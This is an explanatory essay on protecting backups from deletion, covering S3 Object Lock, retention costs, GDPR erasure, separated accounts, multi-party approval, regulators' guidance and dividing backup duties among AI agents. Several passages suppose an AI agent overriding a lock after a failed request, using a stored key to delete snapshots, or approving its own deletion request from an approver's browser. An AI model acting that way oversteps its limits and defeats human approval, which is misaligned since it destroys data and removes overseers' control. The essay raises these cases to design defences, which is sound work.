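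In governance mode, a program that has the bypass permission must also add a line to its request to override the lock. AWS's web console adds that line automatically, so a person with the permission could override the lock there without meaning to. For managed databases, by contrast, AWS gave people in the console more safeguards than programs. Requiring the extra line would stop a script whose author hadn't planned for it. It probably wouldn't stop an AI agent for long, because an agent can look up the missing line after its first request fails.

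A request to delete a locked version from S3 returns an "Access Denied" error if it gives the version's ID. If it gives only the object's name, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, so the backup appears to be gone although the locked version is still there. Staff who don't know about delete markers could then give up on data they still have. With an AI agent, the misleading success message may even help, since the agent has no obstacle to work around.

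AWS also offers *variable retention* for objects whose retention period isn't known in advance. The owner puts a hold on the object and chooses a duration, such as 60 days. While the hold is on, the earliest deletion date stays 60 days away. When someone releases the hold, S3 fixes the date at 60 days after the release. Shortening the duration doesn't make that date earlier. In compliance mode, if an administrator releases every hold by mistake, there are still 60 days to notice before the objects can be deleted.

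### Self-securing storage

Write-once media, such as optical discs, are much older than cloud storage. The idea of a storage system that keeps old data regardless of its users' commands goes back at least to 2000, when *Self-Securing Storage*, by Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, described a prototype called S4.

They were worried about intruders. Someone who takes over a computer's administrator account can erase its logs and files, and any backup that the operating system controls. Strunk and colleagues therefore moved the protection into the storage device, which has its own processor and software and doesn't trust the computer it serves. It works as follows:

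- S4 keeps the old version of a file at every change, without waiting for anyone to request a snapshot.
- It guarantees to keep each old version for a set time, called the *detection window*.
- It logs every request in a file that only the device can write to.
- Users can read their old versions and hide them from other people, but can't erase them.
- Erasing history or shortening the window requires separate access, such as a physical switch on the device or a closely guarded key.

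An intruder can still attack S4 by writing so much data that the space for old versions runs out. The device could then discard the oldest versions, which would let the intruder destroy the history; stop keeping new ones, which would lose track of what the intruder did next; or refuse all writes, which would stop everyone's work. Strunk and colleagues proposed slowing down any computer that writes suspiciously fast, so that a person has time to step in, but they hadn't yet tried this in practice.

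The protection was practical even then. The estimates were based on reserving 10 gigabytes of a 50-gigabyte disk for old versions. A server that wrote 143 megabytes a day could keep more than 70 days of history, and one that wrote a gigabyte a day could keep 10 days. Compression and storing only the differences between versions would extend these periods about fivefold. The design's basic overhead slowed the system by less than 13%, though clearing out expired versions could halve its speed in the worst case.

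As with S4, the machine writing data to Object Lock can't override the storage system's retention rules. The main difference is that S4 keeps every change automatically, while Object Lock protects only what someone has copied into the bucket. If the nightly dump fails, changes made since the last successful dump are unprotected.

### Choosing the waiting period and the retention length

Suppose the small company's database holds 200 gigabytes, 2 of which change each day. Storage costs $0.015 per gigabyte per month, Railway's price for buckets.

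The company first chooses how long to keep deleted volumes before erasing them. When Monday is a public holiday, nobody is at work for 87 hours, from 18:00 on Friday until 09:00 on Tuesday. Staff may need another nine hours to find out what happened and cancel the deletion. The wait should therefore be at least 96 hours, or four days, and a week would leave some margin. If the company deletes 100 gigabytes of old test volumes every week, a one-week wait costs about $1.50 a month.

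Backups must be kept long enough to cover damage that people are slow to notice. If such damage takes ten days to discover on average, the earlier detection-time formula gives the chance that a clean copy still exists when someone finds the damage. The company makes a full copy every week and saves only the changes on other days.

A saved change is useless without the full copy it builds on, which can be up to six days older. To restore any day in the last 60, the company must lock every file for about 67 days. It then holds up to ten full copies (2,000 gigabytes) and 134 gigabytes of changes.

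| Days the company can go back | Chance that a clean copy remains | Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 428 GB | $6 |
| 30 | 95% | 1,274 GB | $19 |
| 60 | 99.8% | 2,134 GB | $32 |
| 90 | 99.99% | 2,994 GB | $45 |

Extending the period from 30 days to 60 costs about $155 more a year. If slow damage happens once in ten years, the extension saves the data about once in 210 years, so it pays for itself if the loss would cost more than about $33,000. Extending the period from 60 days to 90 adds another $155 or so a year, but pays for itself only if the loss would cost more than about $660,000. For most small companies, 60 days would be a reasonable choice.

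The average of ten days is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because a company that has never had such an accident can only guess at it. If the true average is 30 days, the chance at 60 days falls to 86%. Locking monthly copies for a year would cover most of the difference, for another $36 a month.

### The cost of keeping unwanted data

With delays and locks, companies keep paying to store data that someone has tried to delete. In the example, the bill is small because only 1% of the database changes each day. If all of it changed every day, 67 days of copies would take up 13,400 gigabytes and cost about $200 a month. A company can reduce that by leaving temporary files out of its backups. Strunk and colleagues didn't allow such exceptions in S4 because an intruder could hide tools among the excluded files, but that risk matters less to a company that is mainly worried about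 accidents.

Besides adding to the price of storage, delayed deletion can stop users from reusing the space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous customer couldn't start a new service on Railway's free plan because a deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. Providers could avoid this by not counting volumes that are waiting for deletion. An AI agent that deletes something to free disk space may also find that the free space hasn't changed, and delete something else.

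### Erasure requests and immutable copies

A more serious objection comes from privacy law. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and it must do so without undue delay unless it has a valid reason to keep the data. It normally has a month to respond. If a customer asks on 1 March and the company has locked the previous night's backup for 67 days, it can't remove the customer's data from that copy until early May.

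Regulators have accepted some delay for backups. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a nearly identical law, allows data to stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on an established schedule. The organisation must put the data "beyond use", meaning it doesn't use the backup for any other purpose, and must tell the person what will happen to their data. Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, expects organisations to erase data from backups where this is technically possible. Where it isn't, they must make sure restoring a backup doesn't bring the person's data back.

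A company can meet both sets of conditions as follows:

1. It erases the person from the live database promptly.
2. It tells the person when the last backup that contains their data will expire.
3. It adds the person's internal account number to a list kept outside the database.
4. After any restore, it erases everyone on the list again before the service reopens.
5. It removes the number from the list once the last of those backups has expired.

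The fourth step needs a script that deletes customers in bulk, so the company should check how many customers the script will delete before running it.

These replies are much more convincing for a lock of two months than for one of ten years, which would be hard to describe as an ordinary backup schedule. A variable-retention hold that nobody ever releases has the same problem. Longer locks suit records that the law requires a company to keep, since the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that must be kept under EU or national law. But an exemption for invoices doesn't cover a backup of the whole customer database. AWS notes that a consultancy has assessed Object Lock for use under American rules on financial records.

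Some companies instead encrypt each person's data with a separate key and delete the key when the person asks for erasure, which works even on locked backups. But a faulty script could then quickly destroy everyone's data by deleting the keys. A mistaken deletion can be permanent if the company keeps no copies of the keys, but locking copies for as long as the data makes erasure take as long as before. Keeping copies for 30 days is a workable compromise that leaves time to notice a mistake and still completes most requests in about a month.

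### What a lock leaves exposed

A lock preserves whatever the backup job wrote, including corrupted data, so immutable copies need restore tests as much as any others.

Locks also expire, after which routine clean-up can delete the copies. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. Someone who discovers damage after five weeks has only the monthly backups, and only if they had turned on that schedule. Variable retention helps because the countdown to expiry doesn't start until someone releases the hold.

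The bucket's default lock period is another weakness, even in compliance mode. An administrator, or an agent using the administrator's key, can't shorten existing locks but may be able to cut the default from 67 days to one. Every new backup would then lose its protection after a day, and within ten weeks the last of the 67-day locks would have expired. A nightly check of the newest backup's lock expiry date would catch the change.

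A program can also make the lock too long. S3 accepts periods of up to 100 years, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*. In the example, each full copy costs $3 a month to store. If a faulty job made a full copy every night and locked each for a century in compliance mode, the company would be paying nearly $1,100 a month after a year and couldn't delete any of the copies. AWS lets owners set minimum and maximum retention periods for a bucket. AWS says they can also use governance mode to test a retention period before locking anything in compliance mode.

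Object Lock also doesn't protect the encryption key, whose deletion makes locked data as unreadable as any other.

According to AWS, the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention date is to delete the whole AWS account. AWS usually lets customers reopen a closed account for 90 days, so closing it works like another soft delete, but nobody can restore from the backups while it is closed. The provider can also cut off an account itself, as Google did to Railway in May 2026. After that suspension, The Pragmatic Engineer advised Google Cloud's customers to have a "plan B" in case Google deleted or blocked their accounts. A retention date can't serve as that plan, because the provider that enforces it also controls the account.

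## Backups under separate control

Locks and waiting periods still depend on the account that holds the backups and the provider that runs it. A company can reduce this dependence by ensuring that no single login, person or organisation controls both the live data and every backup.

### Push and pull backups

In a *push* backup, the production system logs in to the backup store and writes the copy. In a *pull* backup, the backup system logs in to production and reads the data. The same data crosses the network either way, but whichever system logs in holds the credential.

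The small company in the earlier examples pushes its dumps, so its main account holds a key to the backup account. BorgBackup, a free backup program, has the same weakness in its simplest setup. An intruder on the machine that sends the backups can use the program to delete all of them from the server, according to BorgBackup's *Frequently asked questions*.

One remedy is *append-only* mode, which is meant to let a machine add backups but not permanently remove any. It is weaker than it sounds. In *questions about append-only mode repository*, a user on BorgBackup's mailing list noted that the server still accepts a delete command in this mode and logs it. The deletion takes effect when a trusted machine with full permissions next cleans up the store. Unless someone checks the log first, the routine clean-up finishes the intruder's work. (The message dates from 2018, and the details may have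 changed.)

The other remedy is to have the backup server pull data from production. This protects the backups from production but can expose production to the backup server. To mount a client machine's whole disk, the server needs root access, and BorgBackup's *Backing up in pull mode* warns that the server "could cause unlimited damage to the client". A login that can only read the necessary files is much safer.

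Proxmox makes a backup server for virtual machines, and a second, off-site server can pull copies from the first. In the setup described in the forum guide *Hardening Proxmox Backup Server*, the off-site server has a token that can read the first server's backups but can't delete them or upload new ones. The first server needs no login to the off-site server. Deletions can still spread if the `remove-vanished` option is on, because it deletes the off-site copies of any backups that have disappeared from the first server. According to Proxmox's *Managing Remotes & Sync*, that option requires permission to prune the off-site store, so withholding the permission prevents these deletions.

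| | Push | Append-only push | Pull with a read-only login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login that production holds | Can write and delete backups | Can add backups and request deletions | None |
| Login to production that the backup system holds | None | None | Can read the data |
| What an actor in production can do to old copies | Delete them | Request deletions that a later clean-up may carry out | Nothing, unless the backup system copies deletions |
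| What an actor in the backup system can do | Delete the backups | Delete the backups | Delete the backups and read live data |

In all three arrangements, an actor in production can spoil future backups by damaging the data before the next copy.

### Five steps of separation

Pulling determines where one credential is stored. The table lists five further steps, and each row applies to a company that has already taken the steps above it.

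| Step | Failure domains it removes | Failure domains that remain | Cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second account | The main account's own permissions, and its closure | Stored keys, a shared login system, the provider | Storage for another copy | Slightly longer, because the restore crosses accounts |
| Second identity system | A stolen company login, or loss of the main login system | Anyone who administers both systems, the provider | A second set of users to maintain | Shorter if the main logins are down, otherwise slightly longer |
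| Approval of deletion by several people | One administrator, or a program with that administrator's login | Careless approvers, the provider | Staff time | No change, unless restores also need approval |
| Second provider | The first provider's mistakes, outages and suspensions | Shared backup software, encryption keys and staff | A second storage bill and transfer charges | Often hours longer, because data has to move |
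| Offline media | Anything that acts only over a network | Faulty media, lost keys, damage where the media are kept | Media, transport and handling | Hours to days |

### A second account and a second identity system

AWS offers a *logically air-gapped vault* for backups. The name is a little misleading, because an air gap means there is no network connection. The vault is online, and permissions separate it from the customer's other systems.

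AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that keeps backups in an account owned by AWS's backup service. The vault is always locked in compliance mode, with a minimum retention period of at least seven days. AWS encrypts it with an AWS-owned key by default. Customers can supply their own key instead, but AWS advises them to keep it in another account, in an organisation used only for recovery. Customers can't change the key after creating the vault.

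Security automation can also stop new backups from reaching the vault. To copy a server's backup there, AWS briefly shares it with the account that stores the vault. Some companies run programs that revoke any sharing with outside accounts, and the copy fails unless the program makes an exception for AWS's backup service.

AWS warns that a second account gives much less protection if people log in to both accounts the same way. It also points out that an intruder with root access to the backup account can lock the owner out while the backups remain intact in the vault.

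To deal with such lockouts, AWS (2025) added *multi-party approval* to these vaults. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes the process:

1. The company creates a second AWS organisation for recovery, with its own login system.
2. It appoints a team of approvers there and sets how many must agree.
3. It links the team to the vault.
4. If the main account is lost, someone requests access from an account in the recovery organisation.
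5. The approvers get an email and vote in a separate portal.
6. If enough of them agree, the recovery account can restore from the vault but can't change or delete its contents.

AWS charges nothing extra for the approval, only for storage and transfers between regions. AWS hosts approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, where the October 2025 outage began, so a company with its vault in Frankfurt would depend on Virginia to regain access. It could reduce this risk by sharing the vault with a recovery account beforehand, though that account could then read the backups without approval. The approvers also need email that works without the main account, and the small company has no such email.

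If someone closes the account that owns the vault, the recovery account can still restore backups from the vault until the period for reopening the closed account ends. After that, the backups are inaccessible.

### Approval of deletion by several people

While AWS's approval team controls access to backups, the multi-user authorization feature in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, restricts who can delete them. Without it, a single administrator can shorten the soft-delete period, or stop a backup and delete its data immediately, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*.

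Azure's multi-user authorization feature uses a *Resource Guard*, a separate object with a different owner. According to Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, a backup administrator who wants to delete protected backups asks the Guard's owner for a temporary role. Azure checks for that role before it deletes the backups, and the owner must make sure the role is withdrawn afterwards.

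Turning off soft delete and removing the Guard's protection always require the second person. The company can exempt other operations, including deleting backup data, shortening retention and turning off immutability, so it should check that nobody has exempted them. The owner also has to grant the backup administrator the right role, because the broader Contributor role would let the administrator delete the Guard itself.

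Microsoft compares three places to put the Guard. The same subscription (a container for resources and billing) as the vault is the easiest to set up but gives the least isolation. A different subscription gives more, and a different tenant, which has its own directory of users, gives the most but is the hardest to test. In all three places, the Guard covers only the backups in the vault, so an administrator can still delete the live database.

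A second person helps only if they examine the request. Atlassian's reviewers approved a script without checking which sites it would delete. A request to delete backups should therefore state how many copies it would delete, their dates, and the newest copy that would remain.

Requiring more approvals improves safety but adds delay. Suppose a team has five members, each with a 70% chance of responding within an hour, that an intruder has a 2% chance of controlling any one member's account, and that all these chances are independent.

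| Approvals required | Chance of getting them within an hour | Chance that the intruder controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 97% | 1 in 260 |
| 3 | 84% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 53% | 1 in 1.3 million |

Two or three approvals look sensible. The last column is too optimistic if all five members use the same login system, because one stolen administrator's login could then control every account. A public holiday would lower all the response rates at once. A slow answer to a deletion request does little harm, so a company can require more approvals to delete backups than to restore them.

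### A second provider

UniSuper had backups with a second provider. Such backups survive events that affect everything a customer keeps with the first provider, such as the suspension of Railway's account at Google.

The second copy has to be in a form that works at another provider, such as a database dump. If a job in the main account pushes dumps to both providers, one stored key may still be able to delete everything. Having a machine at the second provider pull the dumps avoids this.

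For the small company, keeping another 60 days of backups would cost about $32 a month at the earlier storage price, plus transfer charges. Moving its 200-gigabyte database takes about 27 minutes at one gigabit per second, or nearly four and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Staff must then load the data and start the application. Keeping servers ready at the second provider shortens the recovery but costs more.

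### Gmail's restoration from tape, 2011

On 27 February 2011 some Gmail users found their accounts empty. In *Gmail back soon for everyone*, Google's Treynor (2011) attributed this to a bug in a storage software update, which affected 0.02% of users. Google kept several copies of their mail in different data centres, but the bug had deleted some of them. Google stopped the update, went back to the old version and began restoring the mail from tape.

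The tapes were offline, so the bug couldn't reach them, but restoring data from them was slow. On 1 March Google had read the remaining data from the tapes but was still processing it for 0.012% of users, or three-fifths of those affected. Late on 2 March Treynor reported that Gmail should be back to normal for the vast majority of them. He said that no email had been lost, but messages sent to the affected users over a period of 20 hours had probably not reached them, and the tapes couldn't restore mail that had never arrived.

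Google later wrote that this was the first large-scale use of its tape system to restore live customer data. Staff had simulated such losses many times, so they could estimate how long the work would take. They recovered over 99% of the data before the estimated time and finished the last accounts within several hours of it. Google still concluded that four days without email was perhaps too long, and adopted 24 hours as a starting point for judging future outages.

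This is good evidence that a copy on a different medium can survive a software fault that destroys online copies, but weaker evidence that it would survive an intruder or an agent with a login to the backup system. The Gmail tapes, unlike those for Google Music, were not trucked to outside storage. They were presumably in tape libraries, which software can operate, so a program with control of a library might have been able to erase them, which it could not do to a disk in a safe.

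Some systems instead connect the backup store only briefly. If it is connected for one hour a day, an accidental deletion at a random moment has about a 4% chance of falling in that hour. But an intruder can wait for the connection, and a faulty program that runs all day will be running when the store connects.

### What regulators and security agencies ask for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), is binding law. It covers financial organisations such as banks, insurers and investment firms, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022).

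Under Article 12(3), a financial organisation that restores backups with its own systems must use systems that are "physically and logically segregated" from the source system. The regulation doesn't define "own systems" or "source system", and someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, what they meant. Its answer, *DORA038*, interprets "own systems" as those under the organisation's full control and responsibility. These systems must not be directly connected to the main system, and must be secure against unauthorised access and corruption.

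This requirement covers where an organisation restores its data. A bank could meet it with a separate recovery system and still let one administrator delete both the live data and the backups, so the bank must address that risk separately.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers several ways to protect backups from destruction in its *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, which is guidance and isn't binding by itself. The strictest forbids destructive requests from any customer account, including administrator and machine accounts. The customer and the backup service must authorise any exception *out of band*, meaning through a separate channel agreed in advance.

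Other principles cover lockouts, corrupted backups, encryption keys and alerts. The NCSC suggests keeping paper copies of the master encryption key and of a passphrase that staff can give the provider by phone if they are locked out. Alerts should go out when backups stop or someone attempts a mass deletion, even if the attempt fails.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes storage guidance for federal agencies, and other organisations can follow it voluntarily. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), a draft revision of that guidance, gives more attention to threats against backups. Agencies remain under the current edition (NIST, 2020) until NIST completes the revision.

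Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend that servers be unable to change their own backup settings. They say that copies for "non-malicious recovery", from hardware failure or human error, may include snapshots close to production, but copies for recovery from an attack belong in a separate cloud account with separate management and credentials. If those copies hold sensitive information, only one person or a very small group should have access to them.

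AI agents fit this division poorly. An agent's mistake isn't malicious, so a company might rely on nearby snapshots to reverse it. But an agent that finds a stored key could delete those snapshots too. A company is safer choosing backups based on what the actor can reach, regardless of intent.

### Does separation slow recovery?

Separation often slows recovery. Staff may have to wait for approvals, transport a disk or move data between providers. Restoring into an isolated system first, as Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend after an attack, adds another step.

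A company can avoid most of the delay by also keeping a nearby copy. Suppose local snapshots take an hour to restore and survive 90% of incidents, while an isolated copy takes 12 hours and survives them all. With both, the average recovery time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 hours, compared with 12 hours with only the isolated copy. With only the snapshots, the company can recover from 90% of incidents in an hour but can't recover from the rest.

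Separation can even save time when the main account is unavailable, because staff can use a prepared recovery account without waiting for the provider's support team. This depends on having practiced the recovery, as it did for Gmail.

### When an AI agent manages the backups

The second objection is that companies will want AI agents to run their backups as well as their production systems. If one agent has logins to both, keeping the backups in a separate account no longer protects the company from that agent.

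Using two agents helps only if they are separate in practice. Two agents on the same laptop may be able to read each other's keys. If the backup agent carries out the production agent's requests to "remove old copies", the production agent can delete backups without a login to them. Two agents running the same model might also make the same wrong assumption about which copies are duplicates. Requiring approval has a similar weakness, since an agent working in an approver's browser could approve its own request.

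Keeping agents away from backups altogether would solve this, but it would also leave people with the repetitive work that they tend to neglect, such as restore tests. Creating and testing copies doesn't require permission to delete them, so a company can divide the duties as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start an extra backup before risky work | The production agent | Can't choose the retention period or overwrite a copy |
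| Copy the data | The backup system, by pulling | Can read production but not change it |
| Test the copies | A second agent in its own test account | Can't reach production or delete a backup |
| Remove expired copies | The storage service, on a fixed schedule | Can't remove a copy early |
| Delete early, shorten retention, stop backups or delete keys | Two people, using a separate login system | Neither can act alone |
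| Restore after an accident | An agent prepares a new system, and a person switches users to it | The agent can't overwrite the damaged system |

Permission to create backups can amount to permission to delete them. If the store keeps only the latest 30 copies, an agent stuck in a loop that makes one every minute will push out every older backup within half an hour. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. The store should also enforce its own minimum retention period, as AWS's vaults do, so that an agent can't create copies that expire the next day. Limiting how many backups the agent can start each day keeps a loop from running up a large bill.

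The testing agent needs to create and delete test databases, so its account should contain nothing else. A restored database may hold working passwords, customers' email addresses and payment keys. Blocking the test system's outside connections prevents a restored application from using them to email customers or charge their cards again. A simple program, not the agent, should record the result of each test.

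The company can test this separation by putting a worthless copy in the backup store and trying to delete it with each agent's login. Every attempt should fail and trigger an alert. Staff should also work out which other credentials each agent can reach, because the test covers only that login. Chandramouli and Hibbard call for a review of isolation at least once a year or, for sensitive systems, every quarter and after each major change. Giving an agent a new login or tool should count as a major change.
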